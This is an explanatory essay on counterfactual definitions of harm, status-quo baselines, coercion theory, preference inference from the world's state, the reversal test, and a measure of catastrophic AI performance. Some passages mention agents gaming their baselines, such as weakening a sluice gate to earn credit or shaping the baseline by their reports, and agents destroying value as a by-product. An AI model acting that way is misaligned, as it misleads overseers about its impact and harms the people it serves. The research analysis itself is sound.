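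This definition handles the assassins through its second condition, which allows the fact that the second assassin didn't fire to be held fixed. It handles the golf clubs through the default, since going without clubs doesn't put Robin below the default if Robin expects none. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same researchers, measures the amount of harm by taking the lower of the default and the utility of the alternative outcome, then subtracting the actual utility. It uses the alternative that gives the largest difference, and counts the harm as zero if that difference is negative.

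The two definitions give different results for the pair of treatments. Suppose the default utility is survival and the options are no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails for the 20% of patients who are neither robust nor responsive to it, and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them. The measure in *Quantifying Harm* therefore gives treatment 1 an average harm of 0.16 per patient. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and treatment 1 would have saved four fifths of them, so the average harm of treatment 2 is also 0.16. This calculation doesn't show the difference that Richens and colleagues set out to capture, because it compares each treatment with the best option for each patient. If treatment 2 is not among the options, the harm of treatment 1 falls to 0.

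Richens and colleagues give another case on which the definitions differ. A soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so by Richens and colleagues' definition the officer did no harm. By the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, he did. That definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If the officer had then swum out, the second sharpshooter wouldn't have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. The officer's choice also counts as strict harm, since a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off.

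The method that gave the right answer about the assassins gives a strange one here. Richens and colleagues avoid this by letting the modeller choose which causal paths to include. They exclude the path through Eve when Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, and include every path when judging the officer. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. The objection is fair, but their own definition depends on a choice of default and a list of options. It is also harder to compute because it requires searching through alternatives and sets of variables. Neither group offers a general rule for making its choices.

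### Two models that fit every trial

In the reservoir example, the agent's verdict changed because its forecast changed, but a verdict about harm can also change when every forecast stays the same.

Suppose a trial finds that 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it, and the rest die. Let $k$ be the share who would recover only without the treatment, and whom it therefore harms. Since 50% recover untreated, a share of $0.5 - k$ must recover either way. Since 60% recover with treatment, a share of $0.6 - (0.5 - k) = 0.1 + k$ must recover only because of it. The remaining patients, a share of $0.4 - k$, die either way. None of these shares can be negative, so $k$ lies between 0 and 0.4. For recovery rates of $p_1$ with treatment and $p_0$ without it, the same argument gives

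$$\max(p_0 - p_1,\, 0) \;\le\; k \;\le\; \min(p_0,\, 1 - p_1).$$

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that these bounds are the tightest the outcome data allow. The table shows three models that all predict the trial perfectly.

| | $k = 0$ | $k = 0.2$ | $k = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Recover only with treatment | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Recover only without treatment | 0% | 20% | 40% |
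| Die either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Chance that a treated patient who died would have lived untreated | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The last row shows how much can depend on the choice of model. If a patient takes the treatment and dies, and her family sues, the treatment certainly didn't kill her under the first model but certainly did under the last. A larger trial wouldn't show which model is right, because no patient can be observed both with and without the treatment.

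Suppose an engineer retrains an agent's world model and it moves from the first column to the last. Its predictions for treated and untreated patients stay the same, so accuracy tests can't detect the change. But if the agent subtracts harm with $\lambda = 1$, the score for treating falls from 0.6 to $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, while the score for not treating stays at 0.5. The agent stops treating patients even though it has learned nothing new about how many will survive. Nothing in its training favored one column over another, so the move could result from a change of architecture or a different random starting point.

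More information about individuals can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In one, 90% recover with treatment and 40% without it. In the other, 30% recover with treatment and 60% without it. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%, but applying the bounds to each group and averaging puts $k$ between 0.15 and 0.35. The test also makes it possible to raise overall recovery to 75% by treating only the first group. But Kallus proves that the range narrows to a single value only if, in almost every group where the treatment decision would change, the outcome is certain under one of the two options.

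Records of what patients choose outside a trial can also help estimate the share harmed. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) discusses an example in which the share harmed could be zero based on trial data alone, but adding such records shows that it is 21%. The paper attributes this precision to hidden regularities in the example, so designers can't count on the same precision elsewhere.

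Where the range of possible harm stays wide, Richens and colleagues suggest using its upper limit in the penalty. The agent's behavior then doesn't depend on which model within that range it has, but the agent is more cautious. Another option is to choose a penalty that avoids the problem. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) gives the example of a judge who decides whether to release, supervise or detain someone after an arrest. A penalty for crimes that a stricter decision would have prevented requires knowing what the same person would do under two decisions, which can't be learned from data. A penalty for being harsher than necessary can depend only on whether the person would have committed a crime under the more lenient decision. The average of this penalty stays the same when a model revision changes only how the outcomes of different decisions are correlated.

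### Whether counterfactual harm should guide decisions

Some statisticians think agents should not use such penalties. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and recommend choosing treatments by their expected results. In the trial above, for example, an agent that penalises the upper limit of harm with $\lambda = 1$ withholds the treatment, and ten more patients in every hundred die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out more generally that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen by counterfactual criteria will usually let more people die than one chosen by expected results.

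This objection applies once harm has enough weight to outweigh a higher survival rate, but not when the treatments have the same survival rate, since avoiding harm then leads to no additional deaths. A designer who sets $\lambda$ above zero should therefore be able to say how many additional deaths they would accept to avoid causing one.

Another difficulty arises when the default changes. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three options for tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

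| Option | Possible outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics would help between one half and two thirds of patients. Weak antibiotics would help the same share compared with strong ones. If a hospital adopts any treatment that is at least as likely to help as to harm compared with its current standard, and then makes that treatment the new standard, it will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the hospital ends up in a worse position by its own criterion, even though each step met that criterion.

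Counting the size of each gain and loss removes the cycle, but the agent's choice then depends on its starting point. The three options have the same average rank, so if rank measures utility, the expected harm of any switch equals its expected benefit. An agent with any positive $\lambda$ therefore keeps whichever option is the default, much as people who are given mugs tend to keep them.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies to Dawid and Senn by proving that preferences about what would have happened can form a coherent theory of decision. It argues that statisticians should let decision-makers choose their own preferences. Coherence is a modest defence, since a coherent policy can still let people die. But it means critics have to argue about values and evidence, and can't dismiss the approach as confused.

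### The model when acting and the model available later

When an agent's model changes after it acts, the act can be judged using either the old model or the new one. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine, after which the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. The doctor harmed the patient, but few people would blame him. Whether he harmed her depends on what the medicine did, so that should be judged using the best model available later. Blame depends on what he could have known, so it should be judged using the model he had when he acted, or should have had.

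The two questions may also need different defaults. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no harm in this case under Richens and colleagues' definition if the default is the standard treatment, because the doctor gave that treatment. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison. One compares the medicine with no treatment to ask whether it harmed the patient, and the doctor's choice with standard practice to ask whether he was negligent.

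In the reservoir example, an agent can deserve blame without doing harm, or do harm without deserving blame. Suppose the town wants as much water as possible. An agent expects the level to be 100 without its action, but acts anyway and leaves it at 80. If engineers later find the leak, the agent did no harm, but its designer should still worry that it was willing to do some. Now suppose the agent has good evidence of a leak, predicts a level of 60 without its action, and leaves the level at 80. If the dam turns out to be sound, the agent's reasonable mistake left the town with 20 units less water than it would have had.

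Judging blame only by the agent's own model would reward ignorance, because an agent that avoided a survey of the dam could use its outdated forecast as an excuse. A fairer standard is the model that a careful agent would have had, given the surveys it could have ordered and what they cost. A designer can keep a copy of the model that the agent actually used, which nobody can do for a doctor. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) suggests that outsiders without such a copy may still be able to use an AI system's behaviour to estimate how much harm the system believes its decisions cause.

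For training, it is usually better to assess harm with the later model, because the agent needs accurate information about the effects of its actions. For an audit of past conduct, the designer should keep the original assessment alongside the revised one. Otherwise, every improvement in the model would change the record of what the agent knowingly did.

A later model may still not settle whether harm occurred. If the only evidence is the trial with recovery rates of 60% and 50%, we can tell the family only that the chance that the treatment killed the patient is somewhere between 0 and 100%. A model that merely fits the trial more closely could not narrow this range, but a test showing that she was allergic to the drug could, because it concerns how the treatment worked in her body.

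Sometimes the parties disagree about which options the model should contain. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its rules allow a driver 10 seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. The manufacturer's model has two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. In that model the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob's model adds the option of alerting him, and he believes he could have swerved safely. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him.

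Both models predict the same outcomes for Bob from hitting the fence and from the collision, but one leaves out a third option, alerting him. Evidence about Bob's driving can help determine whether the alert would have saved him. Blame is a separate question. The car chose the better of the two options it had, so any fault lies with the engineers who left out the alert.

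## Whether the status quo deserves to be the standard

Blaming the engineers assumes that Bob had a right to an alert, and predicting more accurately how the crash would have gone can't establish that he did. Better evidence improves a descriptive baseline, which records or forecasts what happens by default, but a moralised baseline sets out what people have a right to, so it depends on a judgement about rights and duties.

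Suppose the town has paid for 100 units of water, and the level behind the leaking dam would fall to 60 if the agent did nothing. If the agent keeps the level at 80, it improves on the default by 20 units, but the town is still 20 short of what it paid for. Discovering the leak lowers the descriptive baseline from 100 to 60 but doesn't change the contract. Facts can still affect what people have a right to. If nobody could have found or repaired the leak, the town may deserve a refund rather than the missing water.

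### Threats and offers

The best-known example of a conflict between the two baselines comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the simplified version of his analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another when the first credibly announces that a choice will have a consequence that makes it less attractive, and the second avoids that choice partly for this reason.

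A robber who demands "your money or your life" threatens to make his victim worse off if she refuses, while an employer who promises wages for work offers to make a worker better off if she agrees. Telling threats from offers therefore requires a baseline. As Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Nozick used two: the course of events people would normally expect and the course morality requires. The two coincide in the robbery, since people normally expect strangers not to shoot them and morality requires strangers not to.

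In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if, and only if, the slave performs a certain task. The slave would normally expect a beating, so the proposal is an offer by the descriptive baseline. Morality requires the owner not to beat him or own him at all, so the same proposal is a threat by the moralised baseline.

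Nozick chose between the baselines by asking which course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. Nozick also imagined a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for \$20 and now demands an unpleasant task as well. Morality does not require the dealer to supply drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so by Nozick's rule this is a threat too. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that Nozick switches frameworks between the two cases.

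Giving preferences a larger role leads to odd results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Gorr accepts that Smith is coercing Jones if Jones severely disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to stop for a fee.

The descriptive baseline has a further problem if it comes from a model that learns. Before the first beating, an observer's model predicts a peaceful morning, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat. After a month of beatings, the model correctly predicts another beating, and the same proposal counts as an offer. The owner can therefore turn threats into offers by mistreating the slave regularly, much as an agent can earn credit for saving water after weakening a sluice gate.

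### Baselines that include rights

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory of coercion uses a moralised baseline and sets two conditions for coercion. The proposal must be illegitimate, usually because carrying it out would wrong the victim, and the victim must be morally entitled to give in. Someone who damages a car because a criminal would otherwise cut off her arm meets both conditions. Someone who kills a person because a criminal would otherwise trample her flowers doesn't, because she had no right to give in.

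According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer accepted several baselines and chose between them depending on what was at issue. But on his analysis, only a moralised baseline can settle whether coercion is wrong or how far it reduces the victim's responsibility.

Critics say that moralised accounts are circular. People often explain why a demand is wrong by saying that it is coercive, but this explains nothing if the demand is coercive only because it is wrong. A defender can avoid the circle by starting with the threatened act instead of the demand. Beating the slave is wrong whether or not the owner makes a proposal. Because the beating is wrong, the proposal is a threat, and because it is a threat, the slave's agreement doesn't bind him.

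The reply works in the slave case, where nobody now disputes the wrong. Elsewhere it turns every dispute about coercion into a dispute about rights, a difficulty Zimmerman raises in *Coercive Wage Offers*. Suppose a sailor demands an enormous fee to pull a drowning swimmer from the water. He is threatening to violate her right to an easy rescue if she has one, and making a very expensive offer if she doesn't. People must therefore agree on whether she has that right before they can agree on whether the demand is coercive.

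Zimmerman prefers a morally neutral baseline, and adds that even an offer can coerce if the person making it is keeping the recipient from something better. For example, an employer can coerce people by offering them low wages while preventing them from working elsewhere. Other philosophers, such as Scott Anderson, avoid baselines. Anderson explains coercion in terms of the coercer's use of greater power to limit someone's options, which the slave owner does regardless of how he usually treats the slave.

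Designers of artificial agents face a similar choice. An agent with a descriptive baseline needs no theory of rights, but it accepts any mistreatment its model has learned to predict. A moralised baseline avoids this only if somebody writes down the relevant rights.

### What the present state reveals about preferences

A designer who can't list what people want may hope to infer it from how they have arranged the world. Lindner and colleagues divide the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else in the environment. They describe a penalty for large changes as a rough approximation of the second part. The approximation assumes that people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves.

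In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) use this assumption to infer people's preferences from evidence such as intact vases. Their algorithm models how people might have acted before the robot arrived and estimates which preferences would have led them to leave the environment as it is. In small test environments, it inferred both which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things organised. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably avoided it on purpose, so the robot should too.

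The strength of this evidence depends on what the robot believes about the past. Suppose the two routes are equally long, people who don't mind walking on the carpet would choose it half the time, and people who do mind never would. If people don't mind, the chance that five trips would all avoid the carpet is 1 in 32. A robot that began with even odds and believes five trips were made should therefore be 97% confident that people want to protect the carpet. If it then learns that the builders finished the house this morning and nobody has made any trips, its confidence should return to 50%, even though the carpet hasn't changed.

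In principle, the method requires simulating every past that could have led to the present state, which is feasible only in small worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead train models to simulate human actions backwards from the observed state. Given a single state from an expert performance, their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator. A real town is harder because its present state results from accidents and the actions of many people with conflicting aims.

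Inferring people's preferences from the present state is most reliable for things they could easily have changed. A robot can learn something about the owners of a busy house from an untouched carpet, but it can't conclude from a drought that they like dry weather. The present state also most strongly reflects the preferences of those who had the power to shape it. A robot that arrived at a slave owner's estate and assumed that people had arranged it to their liking would learn what the owner wanted, not what the enslaved people wanted.

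### The reversal test

People also favour the status quo when they have no good reason to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. The researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they already had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

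Bostrom and Ord propose a test for judgements that might reflect status quo bias. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would raise human intelligence.

1. Someone judges that raising average intelligence would make the world worse overall.
2. We ask her whether lowering it would make the world better.
3. If she answers that this would also make the world worse, she must think that intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction does harm.
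4. A quantity that can take a wide range of values usually has few local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.
5. She therefore has to explain why the present value is so good. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she prefers it merely because it is the present value.

The reversal test doesn't prove that a change would be good, and it is less decisive for large changes, since a wide interval is more likely to contain an optimum. Someone can also pass the test by accepting that a change in the opposite direction would be good. Michael Sandel, for example, opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think that parents should have less control than they do now.

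Another way to pass is to point to what would be lost in making the change. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the American one, but the United States might still lose more by switching than it would gain. Bostrom and Ord reply that such losses occur once, whereas the benefits continue. A change that loses 20 at the start and gains 3 a year comes out ahead after seven years. This reply is weaker for an agent whose world model keeps changing. If each revision suggests a new best value and the agent adopts it, the agent may switch again before the benefits of the last change have made up for the loss.

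Someone can also defend the status quo by appealing to risk. If a change has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, it loses 10 on average, which is a good reason to leave things alone. But an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 10 favours the change. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty alone supports neither side, and that people may overrate the danger because they find losses easier to imagine than unfamiliar benefits.

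Their double reversal test addresses both objections using both meanings of "status quo". Suppose a chemical that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would want the therapy, since it keeps intelligence at its present level. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise if nobody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add poison to the water to prevent this. People who would let intelligence rise are accepting the social difficulties and risks of adjusting to it, so they have reason to accept higher intelligence in a world that never had the chemical.

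People preserve the status quo in both parts of the story, but in the first part it means how things are now, and in the second it means how things would continue without intervention. The comparison leaves out the expense and risk of the therapy, which people have already borne by the time the chemical disappears. Bostrom and Ord's assumption that the therapy is cheap and safe therefore matters to the argument.

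The reversal test and Shah and colleagues' method are compatible. The status quo deserves more trust where people have been able to correct it. Someone who objects to making a room either warmer or colder can explain why the current temperature would be best by saying that the people in the room set the thermostat. A reservoir level that the town adjusts every week may be near an optimum for the same reason. A level that results from an undiscovered leak has no such explanation, so an agent that treats it as ideal fails the reversal test.

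The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related objection in his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the United States Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Sunstein argued that the judges treated the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as natural, and so saw regulation as taking sides. But that distribution was partly a product of law, since legal rules determine who owns what and which agreements courts enforce. In 1923, the Court treated a minimum wage as a subsidy that employers had to pay to workers. In 1937, it upheld a minimum wage and described unduly low wages as a subsidy from the community to employers. The Court had moved the baseline from the lowest wage workers would accept to one they could live on. Sunstein's argument means that judges who use the existing distribution as a baseline have to defend that choice,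 though it doesn't show that the distribution is unjust.

### How much of the present an agent could undo

Even an unjust or inefficient status quo can be far better than what might replace it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the world without an AI agent as one end of a scale for measuring damage. Researchers usually compare an agent's performance with the best possible, but an agent can fall well short of that and still do good. The worst possible performance is also a poor comparison, because it is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, whereas the paper is concerned with agents that pursue the wrong goal and destroy what people value as a by-product.

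Let $r^*$ be the reward function that represents the designer's preferences, and $\gamma$ a discount factor. The value of a trajectory $H = (S_0, S_1, \ldots)$ is

$$r^*_\gamma(H) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^*(S_{t+1}).$$

The baseline value is $V^{\varnothing} = E\big[r^*_\gamma(H^{\varnothing})\big]$, where $H^{\varnothing}$ is the trajectory that follows if nobody deploys the agent. People still act in this trajectory, so conditions can improve over time. An agent does damage if its performance falls below the baseline value, even if it only knocks over a vase, so measuring how bad the damage is requires another reference point.

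Marklund and colleagues call this the orthogonal value, $V^{\perp} = E\big[r^*_\gamma(H^{\perp})\big]$. The trajectory $H^{\perp}$ is random and statistically independent of the designer's preferences, and it has the simplest distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Roughly, it is a world whose arrangement has nothing to do with what people want. The actual world is different partly because people have improved it and will keep improving it. Their preferences have also evolved to fit it. For example, they need oxygen, which the air contains without anyone having arranged it.

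For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\varnothing}.$$

When the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value and $V$ lies between them, the largest $\eta$ that satisfies this condition is

$$\frac{V^{\varnothing} - V}{V^{\varnothing} - V^{\perp}}.$$

This is the degree of catastrophe, the share of the world's advantage over an unrelated arrangement that the agent undoes.

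Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a board of 48 by 48 squares whose opposite edges are joined. The reward is close to 1 near one desirable square and close to −1 near one undesirable square. The designer can't yet say where either square is, and each is equally likely to be anywhere, so every square has an expected reward of 0. A trajectory that is independent of the two squares therefore has an expected value of 0.

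The world without the agent does better. It usually starts within about ten steps of the desirable square, because people have already moved it there, and at each step it moves one square closer with probability 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the favourable start contributes about 4.1 to the baseline value and later improvement adds about 3.7, for a total of 7.8. No trajectory can be worth more than 10, since the reward never exceeds 1.

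Suppose an agent's performance is 2. The degree of catastrophe is $(7.8 - 2)/7.8 \approx 0.74$. The designer then learns that people would have improved the world much more slowly, which lowers the second contribution from 3.7 to 0.9 and the baseline value to 5. If the estimate of the agent's performance stays at 2, the degree falls to $(5 - 2)/5 = 0.6$. The agent behaves as before, but the designer now thinks it has destroyed less. The orthogonal value stays at 0 because it doesn't depend on how the world would develop without the agent.

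Because the degree is a proportion, it can exaggerate small losses in a world that is already close to ruin. If the baseline value were only 0.5, an agent with a performance of 0 would reach a degree of 1 after destroying very little. A designer should therefore also report the size of the loss.

Performance is also an average, so a design can score well despite a small chance of disaster. Suppose a design has a 90% chance of producing an agent worth 9 and a 10% chance of producing one worth 0. Its performance is 8.1, above the baseline value of 7.8, so the design is beneficial under the definition despite a 10% chance of losing everything people have built up.

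A board position is hard to see as a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues also discuss the building game Minecraft. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. A 12-character Python expression can define a distribution that gives every arrangement of blocks the same probability. An arrangement drawn from this distribution would almost certainly contain no city, neither the player's own nor anything like the one the player most detests, in which every building resembles a giant spider. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that the same holds for any distribution with an equally short description, because describing either city would take more than 12 characters.

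This argument depends on the language of the description. Marklund and colleagues concede that someone could construct a language in which the best possible city has the shortest description, although they consider such languages pathological. After an ontology change, if a designer measured simplicity in the new model's terms and that model had a single symbol for a flourishing city, the orthogonal value could become very high without any change in the world. The designer should therefore choose an ordinary programming language in advance and keep it when the model changes.

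### Why the designer's uncertainty counts

The averages in these definitions require probabilities for how the world works, what state it is in and what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues take these probabilities from the designer or another outside judge. The designer may lack facts about the world. She may also be unsure how to write down what she knows or wants, because she has not had time to work it out in detail.

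Many researchers use the agent's initial beliefs instead. But the designer usually supplies those beliefs as part of the agent's program, so a test that relied on them would judge the design by one of its own components. Suppose a faulty world model leads the agent to predict that the world would be worth only 2 without it. If the agent then produces an outcome worth 2, it does no damage by its own estimate. But if the designer estimates that the world would have been worth 7.8 without the agent, the same outcome destroys about three quarters of that value.

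Using the designer's beliefs also makes it harder for the agent to influence the baseline, unless she relies on the agent's own reports.

### Shifting baselines

Marklund and colleagues start the baseline trajectory from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. If a designer deploys several agents in turn, each later agent's baseline starts from the world the previous agent left behind.

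The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. He argued that scientists in his field measured losses from the fish stocks at the start of their own careers, so a long decline looked like a series of modest ones. Pauly urged them to use old anecdotes, such as the complaint of a colleague's grandfather that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets.

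Suppose each new agent destroys a tenth of the value the world would have had without it, and the designer then uses the remaining value as the baseline for the next agent. The table starts from a baseline value of 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0.

| Agents deployed | Value remaining | Degree from the latest baseline | Degree from the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
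| 5 | 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

A reviewer who approves any agent with a degree of 0.1 or less would approve all twenty. An engineer who keeps resetting a language model's reference policy can overlook a large total change in the same way.

Keeping the original figure shows the total loss but not its cause. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 10% per generation, from 100 tonnes to 35 over ten generations. If warmer water alone would have reduced it by 5% per generation, the stock would have fallen to 60 tonnes without fishing, so fishing accounts for 25 of the 65 tonnes lost. To work this out, scientists need the original record and a model that projects the stock forward from it without fishing. When they improve the model, they should recompute the 60-tonne estimate but keep the original record of 100 tonnes.
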